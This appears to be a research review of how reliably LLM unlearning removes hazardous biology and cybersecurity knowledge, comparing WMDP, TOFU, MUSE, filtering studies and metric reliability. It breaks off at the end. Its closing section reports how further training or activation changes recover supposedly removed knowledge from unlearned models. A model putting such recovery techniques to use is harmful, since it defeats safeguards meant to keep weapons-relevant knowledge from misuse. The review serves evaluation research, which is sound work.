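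The experiment provides limited evidence about unlearning because O'Brien and colleagues did not test circuit breaking alone. They compared the unfiltered model, the filtered models, and filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking. The filtered models were already near chance, so adding circuit breaking could not lower their closed-book scores much further. It remains unknown how a model trained on the hazardous papers and then unlearned would do on the 1,000 questions, although the team has released both kinds of model and someone could test this with few resources.

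### Training on the test questions

Some methods use the WMDP questions in training, and for these a low WMDP score can't show whether the effect transfers to new questions. One hypothetical method could make a model forget virology, and another could teach it only to avoid the correct letter on the 1,273 WMDP questions. Both would bring WMDP accuracy down to chance or below, but the first model would fail new questions and the second would answer them as well as before.

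*EvoMU*, published in February 2026, used the test in two ways. Besides taking its forget set from the WMDP biology questions, it used benchmark results to choose the method. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes candidate loss functions as short computer programs. The system trains a model with each one, evaluates the result, and ranks the candidates by

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Utility} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Forget}$$

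where the first term measures general ability and the second measures forgetting. The best candidates go back to the language model with their code, training history and full evaluation scores, and it writes variations on them. After several rounds the system keeps the winner.

Choosing the best of many candidates by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is, even if no candidate has trained on the questions. Suppose 50 candidates all had a true accuracy of 30%, and each measured score had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, as it would with 1,273 questions. The lowest score, which would win, would be about three points too low on average. The actual bias is smaller because the candidates answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Training on the questions is a more serious problem because the bias it causes is not limited by sampling error.

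The search in *EvoMU* finds a good loss for a given benchmark. The winning losses differed substantially between TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and *EvoMU* presents this as an argument for tailoring the loss to the task. A developer worried about attackers can't tailor the loss to the attackers' questions, because those questions aren't available.

The usual remedy is to train on some of the questions and test on the rest. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) does this with a method called LOCUS. The method pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and copies the activations of one part of the network from the harmless run into the hazardous run. If the model's preference for the correct WMDP answer then shrinks, that part of the network matters for the hazardous knowledge. LOCUS also makes the reverse swap to test whether the hazardous activations are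 enough to raise the preference. It then estimates which directions in the activations separate the hazardous prompts from the harmless ones, removes the portion of those directions that ordinary tasks don't use, and finally trains only the selected parameters.

WMDP answers help decide where LOCUS changes the model, but the researchers kept the evaluation questions out of all these steps. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.8% in biology, from 61.7% to 39.9% in cybersecurity, and from 59.9% to 38.9% in chemistry, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. LOCUS therefore removed 68%, 59% and 60% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Across the three models in the study, this share ranges from 48% to 68%.

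These results show that LOCUS did more than memorise its training questions. The study does not compare scores on the training questions with scores on the held-out ones, a gap that would directly measure how much was memorised. The difference between LOCUS and RMU, which removed 84% on Zephyr's biology questions, does not measure this gap. The models and methods differ, and even plain gradient ascent applied to the whole network left Qwen3-8B at 38.9% on biology.

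A held-out split protects against memorising, but the two halves still have the same writers, format and sources. Suppose the question writers drew $k$ questions from one paper, and each question lands in either half at random. The chance that a held-out question has at least one sibling from the same paper among the training questions is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

or 75% for three questions per paper and 94% for five. Keeping siblings together would solve this, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP team has not said which question came from which paper.

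The biology questions can be split by topic because they fall into six published categories. A researcher could train on five of them and test on the sixth, such as the 228 questions about viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells. Splitting by topic is even more important for the cybersecurity questions. About 300 of them cover what a given function does and another 298 cover captured network traffic, so a random split would put hundreds of questions of the same type in both the training and test sets.

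Scores on related question sets can also move together for reasons other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology forget corpus so that its specialist content was false, then mixed the result into the last stage of training, hoping that false beliefs would protect the filtered models better than ignorance. False biology should not teach correct answers, yet the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The team suspects that training on text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. If so, scores would also have risen on any other set with the same cues, and the agreement between the two sets would have looked like confirmation of a real change in knowledge.

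### Tests that other people wrote

A test written by different authors, from different sources and in a different format, would avoid most of these problems. Several such tests exist, although none was designed for unlearning.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest in subject. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has gone wrong, and many include an image. It tests knowledge that researchers gain at the bench and seldom write down, whereas WMDP mainly tests facts that appear in papers. A model could lose the facts and keep some of the troubleshooting skill, or the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues mention the test as a harder alternative to WMDP, but their models accept only text.

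LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about everyday research tasks in biology, including finding facts in papers, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. Most of this is harmless, so a lower score after unlearning would be hard to interpret. A vaccine developer would see it as an unwanted side effect, while someone worried about weapons might welcome it, since an attacker needs laboratory skills too. The test would be most useful alongside a hazard test, to show whether a method removes dangerous knowledge without removing ordinary research skills.

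SOSBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how much it knows. It has 3,000 requests in six scientific fields, including biology and chemistry. A model could therefore do well by refusing requests while still having the hazardous knowledge, or badly by answering them with false information. Models trained with RMU often produce meaningless text on hazardous subjects, so their scores would depend on whether the grader counted such text as compliance.

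O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence that filtering may not help on tests of this kind. They took two chat models of 1.7 billion parameters from a separate project, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They attacked both and graded the answers to 250 harmful requests by whether the model complied and how correct and specific its answer was. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. The team hypothesizes that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not a general willingness to comply. The models were small and the filter targeted different material, but the result is a reason not to expect scores on WMDP and SOSBench to change together.

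Some benchmarks test cybersecurity through practical tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model runs commands on a computer, reads the output and tries again until it finds a hidden string. Unlike in a multiple-choice test, the model can't score by guessing or by exploiting the answer options. Success depends on programming and persistence as well as knowledge of attacks, so a model could lose many of the facts in WMDP's cybersecurity section and still finish a task by looking things up or experimenting.

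The table shows which of these question sets the studies by Li, O'Brien, Das and Roy and their colleagues used alongside WMDP to test an unlearned or filtered model. *EvoMU* uses none of them, since its only tests besides WMDP are TOFU and MUSE.

| New questions | Relation to WMDP | Models scored on both | Result on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 withheld biology questions | Same writers and format | Zephyr-7B with RMU; Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B with CUT | Accuracy similar to WMDP before and after |
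| 1,000 generated biology questions | Written from the forget corpus | 6.9-billion-parameter models with filtering, some with circuit breaking added | Filtered model near chance |
| Held-out WMDP questions | Same pool of questions | Three models with LOCUS | 48–68% of above-chance accuracy removed |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Independent | None | – |
| LAB-Bench | Independent | None | – |
| SOSBench | Independent | None | – |
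| Practical cybersecurity tasks | Independent | None | – |

The column of results empties exactly where the questions become independent. Chemistry has only the held-out WMDP questions, and so does cybersecurity.

Part of the reason is probably that the models in this research are too weak for the harder tests. A model that answers 5% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly has 16 right answers, and losing half of them is a drop of only eight, too few to distinguish from chance variation with any confidence. On the Cybench tasks, a chat model like Zephyr-7B would probably score close to zero before unlearning, so there would be nothing to remove. A useful comparison needs a model that does well on both tests before unlearning, which means unlearning a much larger one or paying to train it twice.

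### What developers report about filtering

AI companies have models strong enough for the harder tests, and several say they filter hazardous text out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues list such statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their blog post, they object that no developer had described its method, said how much text it removed, or measured how the filtering affected the model's abilities. They cite the document OpenAI published with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, as an example.

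The serious omission is a score from before the safeguard. A company that trains only a filtered model has no such score, so it can't calculate what share of the ability the filter removed. A low score on a biology test could come from the filter, the model's size or a training mix with little science in it. A high score is somewhat easier to interpret, since it shows that the filter left the ability in place or that the model worked out the answers from other knowledge. Running more hazard tests on the same model would not help, because each would also lack an earlier score for comparison.

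An Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues soon provided a proper comparison, in which filtering removed 33% of above-chance accuracy on WMDP questions. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, where the figure was 42% to 46% on the full set of biology questions. Two teams using different filters and models thus found that filtering lowers WMDP scores with little loss of general ability. This is a valuable replication, but both teams measured the hazard with WMDP, so it does not show that the effect transfers to another test.

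A developer could add a practical test to such a comparison, but would need to interpret the result carefully. Suppose a company removed material about cyberattacks from its training text, and its model scored 72% on a hacking test with the filter and 80% without it. If guessing earned no points, the filter would have removed 10% of the unfiltered model's score.

That would be a much smaller effect than either filtering study found on WMDP, but it wouldn't show that filtering works on multiple-choice questions and fails on practical tasks, because the subject, the filter and the strength of the model would also differ. The subject alone could explain a lot of the difference. Much of what a hacker needs to know about operating systems, networks and programming languages is in ordinary technical text, which no developer would want to remove. If filtering works best on precise facts from a small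 part of the training text, its effect here should be modest. Scores for the same two models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions would help to separate the explanations. The likely cause would be the kind of test if accuracy there had fallen by half, and the subject if it had fallen by a tenth.

None of these developers' figures show scores on several hazard tests changing together. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to showing this. Filtering lowered scores on the multiple-choice and cloze questions and left the model near chance on the generated questions. However, all three sets of questions trace back to WMDP, and they agree only on the large difference between filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues also trained four models, one for each combination of strong and weak filters across the two stages of training, and the smaller differences among these models were not consistent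 across the sets of questions.

| First stage | Annealing | Multiple choice (robust subset) | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter | Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Weak filter | Weak filter | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Weak filter | Strong filter | 36.75% | 25.19% |

Five of the six pairwise comparisons reverse between the two columns. The largest gaps are under three points and within about 1.25 standard errors, so the reversals are probably noise. Still, they show that two tests can easily agree when one of the models is untreated.

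A series of models with steadily stronger unlearning would be a better test. Das and Roy already have such a series for Qwen3-8B. Average WMDP accuracy was 53.7% when they let LOCUS change 0.1% of the parameters, and 41.2% when they let it change 1%. Scoring each model in such a series on the Virology Capabilities Test or on practical hacking tasks would show whether that score also falls at each step or stays the same.

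## The same methods compared across fields, models and benchmarks

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a model will usually look at a comparison of several unlearning methods and pick one that ranks near the top. That works only if the methods would rank similarly on the developer's own model and for the hazards that concern them. Researchers can test this by comparing the same methods across more than one field, base model or benchmark.

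### Five methods on two models

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tests five methods on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B in biology and cybersecurity. Its benchmark, WMDP++, keeps the WMDP questions and adds attacks meant to bring the knowledge back, along with 100 safe "boundary" questions per field on topics close to the hazardous ones. The methods are RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, which removes from each forgetting update the part that would interfere with learning on a small retain set. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions.

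| | Llama 3 8B, biology | Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B, biology | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.1% | 44.4% | 65.9% | 41.8% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 30.2% | 26.6% | 29.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 36.2% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 27.6% | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 27.6% | 30.7% | 25.0% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which method $i$ moves between two rankings of $n$ methods, then

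$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the exact reverse and about 0 for unrelated orders. On Llama, RMU, SimNPO and OrthoGrad take the first three places in both fields, while NPO and ELM swap the last two. The squares add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Between Llama and Zephyr in biology, OrthoGrad stays third but each of the other four methods moves three places. The squares add up to 36 and $\rho$ is −0.8. Eight of the ten pairwise comparisons between methods reverse.

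The same calculation gives similar results for the study's other scores. Here "under attack" means the highest accuracy that any of three attacks achieved. For biology, "related MMLU subjects" means the high-school and college biology questions.

| Score used for ranking | Biology and cybersecurity, on Llama | Biology and cybersecurity, on Zephyr | Llama and Zephyr, in biology | Llama and Zephyr, in cybersecurity |
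|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| WMDP accuracy under attack | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Related MMLU subjects | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Boundary questions | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

All ten correlations between fields are positive, but seven of the ten between base models are negative. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that a ranking of methods in biology also holds in cybersecurity, but a ranking on one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model does not hold on another.

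None of these correlations is statistically significant. Five methods can be ranked in 120 different orders, and ten of those would give a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction, so a result that strong would occur by chance 8% of the time. For a correlation of 0.8 or more, the probability is 13%. With five methods, only an identical or exactly reversed order would be significant at the usual 5% level. The rows of the table also come from the same few models, so they can't be counted as independent evidence.

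Part of the agreement between fields probably comes from testing one unlearned model twice. Three of the five methods on Llama, and four of the five on Zephyr, have exactly the same MMLU score in the biology and cybersecurity results, probably because a single model had unlearned both fields. If the training went too far, that model would do badly on both sets of questions, and the method would rank high for forgetting in both. The MMLU row is the least informative because most of its paired scores are identical.

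The disagreement between base models is also harder to interpret because different people tuned the methods. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used weights that other teams had released for every method except OrthoGrad. For Llama, they trained every model themselves except ELM's, choosing the settings that lowered WMDP accuracy most for the least loss on MMLU. Their RMU runs on Llama lowered MMLU from 60.1% to 40.2% after unlearning biology and to 23.0% after unlearning cybersecurity, which is no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues had both reached biology scores nearly as low with RMU on versions of Llama 3 8B while keeping MMLU at 59% or 60%.

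RMU's first place on Llama is therefore partly due to excessive training. But the two models' rankings still disagree if Xu and colleagues' score of 28.4% replaces the 25.0% in the table: RMU drops to third, and the correlation with Zephyr is still −0.8. SimNPO contributes most to this disagreement, since it removed 98% of Llama's above-chance accuracy in biology but only 50% of Zephyr's, where it came last by 14 points. Whether the cause is the base model or the tuning, either ranking alone would have misled a developer about how SimNPO would do on the other model.

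The share of above-chance accuracy that a method removes can depend on the field, even when the ranking looks stable. NPO removed 90% in biology and 42% in cybersecurity on Llama, and 99% and 55% on Zephyr. Pal and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction for NPO. The RMU results on Zephyr can be used to check measurement, because WMDP++ tested the weights released with the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues put the share removed in cybersecurity at 83%, while the accuracies in WMDP++ give 68%. In WMDP++, the unmodified model scored two points lower and the unlearned model two points higher. Small differences in how researchers run the test can change the share by 15 percentage points when the starting score is close to chance.

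### Safe questions close to the hazardous ones

Diamant and colleagues added the boundary questions because an average over all of MMLU hides damage to knowledge close to the hazardous material. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions in each field into 25 topics and then write four safe questions on each topic. In the biology prompt, they asked for doctoral-level questions about mechanisms, molecular structure, evolutionary history and diagnosis, and ruled out protocols for producing or enhancing pathogens.

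After RMU, Zephyr lost one point on MMLU and three on the biology subjects within it, but its accuracy on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%. The other methods did similar harm. The next table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each method removed, first on the hazardous questions and then on the safe ones.

| | Llama 3 8B, biology | Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B, biology | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity |
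|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100% / 99% | 92% / 100% | 84% / 70% | 68% / 70% |
| ELM | 81% / 69% | 74% / 82% | 96% / 96% | 74% / 86% |
| NPO | 90% / 85% | 42% / 28% | 99% / 99% | 55% / 56% |
| SimNPO | 98% / 95% | 87% / 86% | 50% / 42% | 46% / 48% |
| OrthoGrad | 95% / 83% | 86% / 56% | 86% / 85% | 100% / 93% |

In 19 of the 20 cases, the two shares are within 15 percentage points, and in six, performance fell more on the safe questions. With only 100 boundary questions, the standard error of the second share is up to about 7 points, so most of the gaps could be chance. The one clear exception is OrthoGrad on Llama in cybersecurity. The methods that appeared to remove less hazardous knowledge, such as SimNPO on Zephyr, mostly also did less damage to safe knowledge. Much of the variation in WMDP scores here reflects how much a method degraded knowledge of the whole subject, and very little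 reflects how well it separated dangerous from safe knowledge.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the boundary questions, which is uncertain. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set and found the questions relevant, correct and safe. No expert checked the biology set, because it would have taken too much of a specialist's time. Three language models judged it instead, including GPT-5.2, which had written the questions. Diamant and colleagues argue that the successful check in cybersecurity supports the biology questions too, but a review of cybersecurity questions would not reveal errors in the biology answer key.

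Some of the boundary questions may also give their answers away. The unmodified Zephyr model answered 66% of the WMDP biology questions correctly but 98% of the boundary questions, and the unmodified Llama model answered all 100 boundary questions correctly. Questions meant to require a doctorate should not be that easy for small models. The study reports no test in which models saw only the answer options, without the questions.

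The scores also change with the prompt. When Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers before each biology question, Zephyr's accuracy after ELM rose from 28% to 93%, which moved ELM from near the bottom to by far the best method for preserving safe knowledge. Accuracy after SimNPO fell from 67% to 25%, and SimNPO went from the best method to one of the worst. The unmodified model scored 99% with the same examples. ELM had evidently left most of this safe knowledge in the model, so a low boundary score shows that a user who asks without examples would get poor answers, but not that the knowledge is gone.

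### What changes inside the model

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared unlearning methods by what they do to a model's parameters. They tested 12 methods on four models, using WMDP, TOFU and the news and book parts of MUSE. Because of the cost, they left out TOFU and the news articles for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

Their main measure starts from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in one parameter on how well the model predicts a passage. For a set of passages $C$ and a parameter $\theta_i$, they average the squared gradient of the prediction loss $L$:

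$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that the model's predictions on this text are sensitive to that parameter. Doing this for every parameter in the main weight matrices gives a long list of sensitivities, $\hat F$ for the original model and $\hat F'$ for the unlearned one. The reported shift is the size of the difference between the lists relative to the original:

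$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C) - \hat F'(C) \rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift on the forget text, on "adjacent" text from the same field that the model should still know, and on general text from Wikipedia. They then place each unlearned model in one of four classes:

- **No-op:** the shift is below 1.5% on every text, so almost nothing has changed.
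- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
- **Partially localised:** the shift is larger on the forget text than on the adjacent text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the shift on the adjacent text is at least as large as on the forget text.

The table shows how the classes vary. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added term for the retain text. Adaptive RMU adjusts the size of RMU's target to the model, and SPUL trains a prompt that goes in front of the user's text. On WMDP, the classes were the same for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

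| Method | WMDP, Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP, Qwen3-32B | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | TOFU, Llama 3.1 8B | MUSE books, Llama 3.1 8B | MUSE news, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Localised | No-op | Collateral | No-op | Localised | No-op |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral | No-op | Localised | No-op | Localised | No-op |
| NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral | No-op | Localised | No-op |
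| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | Destructive | Collateral | Destructive | Localised | Destructive | Destructive |
| SPUL | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive | No-op | Destructive | No-op |
| LoKU+FILA | Destructive | Not run | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
| RSV | No-op | No-op | Localised | No-op | No-op | No-op |
| Obliviate | No-op | No-op | Collateral | No-op | No-op | No-op |
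| ATU | No-op | No-op | No-op | No-op | No-op | No-op |

Under WMDP, five of the 12 methods (NPO, SimNPO, DPO, SPUL and ATU) keep the same class on all four models. Changing the benchmark makes more difference than changing the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, only four methods stay in the same class in every column. ATU, RSV and Obliviate do so because they never changed the model much, and LoKU+FILA does so because it damaged the whole model each time.

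NPO shows the largest contrast. On WMDP it shifted Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivities by 6.1% on the forget text and 12.2% on the adjacent text, compared with 13.3% and 0.03% on the MUSE books. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute this to where the model stores the knowledge. It learned hazardous biology during pretraining, mixed with ordinary biology, but learned the books in a separate round of training that left a narrower trace. They also warn that the adjacent books may be an easy control, because the 10,000 parameters most sensitive to them overlap more with those for Wikipedia than with those for the books to be forgotten. The estimate for the forgotten books also uses only the beginning of one of the four.

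Some of the changes of class are weakly supported. RMU's move from "localised" on Llama 3.1 8B to "collateral" on Zephyr, for example, could be noise. On Llama, its shift was 7.05% on the forget text and 6.04% on the adjacent text, with a margin of error of 1.2 points on the latter. On Zephyr, the shifts were 22.10% and 22.55%, a difference well inside the margins. The localisation on Llama also came wholly from cybersecurity. In biology, Llama's shifts were 5.98% and 6.03%, although a separate stability check in the paper gives 5.66% and 4.81%.

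RMU's drop to "no-op" on Qwen3-32B is far too large to be noise, since no shift on WMDP text exceeded 0.1%. But the paper lists one group of settings per method, and for RMU these are the values Li and colleagues used for Zephyr. The target is far smaller than the one they used for Yi-34B, a model about as large as Qwen3-32B, so RMU may have done nothing to Qwen because the target was too small. The grid is good evidence that a method with fixed settings behaves differently on different models, but weaker evidence that a properly tuned method would.

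Ataee and Triantafillou state that the shift in sensitivities describes a footprint in the weights and does not show that knowledge was removed. The shift could come from removing knowledge, suppressing it, or routing it through other parameters. It also does not measure how much the model forgot. Gradient ascent made the forget text about $10^{72}$ times less predictable for Llama 3.1 8B and RMU only about $10^{4}$ times, yet gradient ascent produced the smaller shift on that text, 4.2%.

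The footprint also does not predict the changes in accuracy that users would notice. For the 12 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Ataee and Triantafillou compared the gap between the forget and adjacent shifts with the corresponding gap in accuracy on WMDP and related MMLU questions. The correlation was −0.13. DPO shifted the adjacent text by 17.8%, more than twice its effect on the forget text, but accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. The accuracy tests used just 40 questions from each set, so small drops are uncertain. The researchers recommend using the footprint to choose which models need further testing, and the evidence does not support using it for more than that.

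### How far the metrics can be trusted

Rankings can also change because researchers score the same models differently. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared software framework for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and uses it to test whether each of 12 metrics can tell models that had learned a set of facts from models that had not.

For this they trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Half were trained on the facts to be forgotten about the TOFU authors, sometimes paraphrased or rewritten as biographies, and half on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model from the first half than to one from the second. Faithfulness is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

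They also tested the metrics' robustness on about 400 unlearned models. A metric scored lower if the knowledge seemed to reappear when they stored the model's parameters at lower precision, or if an unlearned model relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them. Either result suggests that the metric had missed knowledge the model still had.

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word, scored highest overall, at 0.85. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, was the most faithful at 0.95 but scored only 0.43 on relearning. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, scored 0.79 on faithfulness. Tests of whether a text was in the training data were mostly faithful, at 0.81 to 0.93, but scored poorly on robustness.

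These results come only from TOFU and one small model. None of the 12 metrics is accuracy on four-option questions, the standard WMDP score, so the results do not show how reliable that score is. Dorna and colleagues caution that a metric may not carry over between benchmarks. MUSE's knowledge questions have short answers, often a single word, whereas TOFU's answers are full sentences. A model can therefore raise its word-overlap score on TOFU by reproducing the sentence pattern without the fact.

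Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU by two overall scores. The first combined forgetting, general usefulness and privacy, where privacy meant resembling a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. SimNPO came first, RMU second and GradDiff (gradient difference) last. The second score left out privacy, and GradDiff came first, RMU fifth and SimNPO sixth. The two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.6, although the models, questions and component scores are the same.

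The reversal comes from how each score treats excessive forgetting. On the forgetting measure, where higher means less remembered, a model trained without the data about the authors scored 0.31, SimNPO 0.32 and GradDiff 0.97. GradDiff's result is a failure if the aim is to match a model that never saw the text, but it looks like a success if the aim is only to remove the facts.

### Removing a capability or removing the effect of particular texts

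*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that deleting specified training texts and suppressing a capability are different problems and should not share a name. It proposes reserving "machine unlearning" for cases where someone specifies exactly which training texts to delete and success means matching a model retrained without them. TOFU and MUSE include a model retrained this way, whereas the paper classifies WMDP as a test of capability suppression because WMDP measures only whether the model has become worse at answering questions in certain fields.

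Papers use different terms for deleting the influence of particular texts and for removing a broader concept. Ataee and Triantafillou call the first "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second, almost the reverse of what Yoon, Jun and No propose. Dorna and colleagues call the two tasks fine-grained and open-ended unlearning. All three papers nevertheless place TOFU and WMDP in different categories.

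The distinction matters for transfer because a method can succeed perfectly at one task and fail at the other. If a developer deleted the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus from the training data and retrained, the new model would meet the deletion standard exactly. It might still fail by WMDP's standard, scoring nearly as well as the old model, because textbooks, reviews and other papers would teach much of the same material. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed far more text than that, and the resulting models still scored about 40%.

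The opposite failure is also possible. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a company that trained a model on mathematical reasoning it had no right to use. The model might stop reproducing those solutions but still solve similar problems using what it learned from them. A test based on the original questions would then show success even though the data still influenced the model. The three also point out that removing a capability requires a policy decision about what it includes. For example, retraining a model can't settle whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

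In practice, the benchmarks differ less than this suggests. Yoon, Jun and No observe that MUSE compares models directly with a retrained one only for privacy. For reciting text and knowing facts, a lower MUSE score is better, as on WMDP. Several later papers also use TOFU without its retrained model and check only that the model no longer gives the right answers.

Dorna and colleagues argue for studying the benchmarks together. Researchers often test a new method on only one of them, because moving the code to another takes a lot of work. RMU first appeared only on WMDP, and NPO was formulated differently for TOFU and MUSE. Comparisons between published results therefore mix differences in the task with differences in the code. With shared code and an equal number of tuning runs for each method, RMU, which was designed for hazardous knowledge, came second on TOFU by the score that includes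 privacy, though the model lost a good deal of general usefulness. Ataee and Triantafillou, using fixed settings and larger models, had found that RMU barely changed anything on TOFU. The contrast suggests that methods sometimes appear not to transfer between benchmarks because they were poorly tuned.

Pooling results across benchmarks makes most sense for claims about causes. The coreset effect, for example, became more credible when it appeared on MUSE as well as WMDP, even though the two define success differently. Pooling makes least sense for scores. An average over WMDP and TOFU would combine scores from WMDP, which rewards a method for driving accuracy down to chance, with scores from TOFU, which penalises it for going too far.

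Neither large comparison shows whether rankings of methods transfer across benchmarks. Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same methods on all three benchmarks but report accuracy only for WMDP and MMLU. OpenUnlearning supports all three, but its published ranking covers only TOFU. Running its eight ranked methods on WMDP with the same base model and tuning budget would allow a direct comparison of the two rankings. With eight methods, a rank correlation of about 0.74 would be statistically significant.

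## Attempts to recover the removed knowledge

Unlearning often leaves much of the knowledge in the model. Researchers have checked this finding on many more benchmarks than the finding that rankings of unlearning methods often change with the base model. They use recovery tests, in which they alter the unlearned model or its input and see whether the missing answers come back. The most common test is relearning, in which they train the model further, ideally on text that does not contain the answers. If the answers return anyway, the model must have kept them in a suppressed form. These tests matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

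### Early results on WMDP

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran several recovery tests on the Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP team had unlearned with RMU. A very small amount of further training restored 94% of the lost biology accuracy, raising it from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the unmodified model. In the same test, 51% of the accuracy lost to NPO came back, as did 81% of the accuracy lost to DPO, which Łucki, Wei and colleagues had used to train the model to refuse. RMU was easier to reverse in this test than the kind of refusal training it was meant to improve on.

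The hazardous text in that test might have taught the model a few answers. But the RMU model still reached 61.6% when the team trained it on harmless biology text instead, and 64.7% when they altered its activations without any training, so new learning can explain very little of either result.

These figures are all for biology. Łucki and colleagues put the cybersecurity results in an appendix because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity score much less, which made those results volatile.

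### Relearning on several benchmarks

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried relearning on WMDP, TOFU and Who's Harry Potter, an earlier test of unlearning the Harry Potter novels. The relearning text was related to the removed material but did not answer the test questions. For WMDP, they removed the answer options from 70 questions and had GPT-4 rate the quality of the model's answers from 1 to 10. For the novels, they measured how closely the model's continuations of 15 passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table gives the score after unlearning and after relearning. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a term that keeps other predictions close to the original model's.

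| | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | WMDP, Llama 3 8B | Harry Potter text, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.92 | 3.69 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 | 2.41 → 4.00 | 0.19 → 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 | 1.00 → 3.03 | 0.23 → 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 2.19 → 6.14 | 2.61 → 3.93 | 0.01 → 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 1.38 → 3.47 | 0.03 → 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | 1.06 → 3.43 | 0.03 → 0.44 |

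Relearning raised scores in all 15 cases, restoring 75% to 124% of the lost score on WMDP and 49% to 91% on the novels. A figure above 100% means the model scored higher than it had before unlearning, so part of the gain must come from something other than recovered knowledge. The WMDP ratings also depend on fluency and relevance, so a model that has stopped producing garbled text will score higher even if some of its facts are wrong.

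On TOFU, the team used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn ten invented authors, then trained it on some of the facts about them. In more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, the model again named books that the new training text didn't mention. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, both on TOFU and in a second Harry Potter test, in which the model had to recover a character's name.

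Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that makes new learning less likely. They collected facts that a model can't infer from one another, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. Their recovery rate is

$$R = \frac{a_u}{a_o}$$

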